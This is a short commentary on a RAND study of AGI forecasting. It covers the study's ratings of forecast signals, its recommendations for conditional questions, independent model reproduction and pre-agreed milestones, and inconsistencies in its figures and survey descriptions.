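In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues find that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to show which forecasters are well calibrated, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates for AGI as a weak one.

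Sarma and colleagues also give a high rating to the shift towards earlier forecasts, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in that direction. This rating seems too generous, because the shift shows only that forecasters' views have changed, and many forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same mistakes.

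Three of their recommendations would make forecasts easier to check:

- Forecasters should answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change if investment fell by half. A single date doesn't tell a government what difference its decisions would make.
- Independent researchers should reproduce the main forecasting models, vary their assumptions and build competing ones. Forecasting institutions should also be independent of the companies whose progress they predict.
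- Governments and companies should decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

They don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses, because people disagree about what a milestone means even after AI has passed it. This is already true of the trigger for software projects. In Redwood Research's demonstrations, AIs completed easily checked software tasks that would take people months, but METR's latest results suggest a horizon of about one week. Whether AI has passed the milestone depends on which tasks count and how often it has to succeed, so a useful trigger would specify both.

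Anyone quoting figures from the study should check them against their sources. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text, and their drafts included wrong dates, misattributed quotations and papers that don't exist. The researchers corrected these errors and checked every reference, but some inconsistencies remain. For example, one chapter gives GPT-3's MMLU score as about 44%, and another as about 43%.

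A more serious inconsistency is in how the study describes the AI Impacts survey with the 2047 median. The study's summary says researchers were forecasting machines that outperform people at every task. A later chapter says they were forecasting machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That standard is much easier to meet and comes from an older survey.
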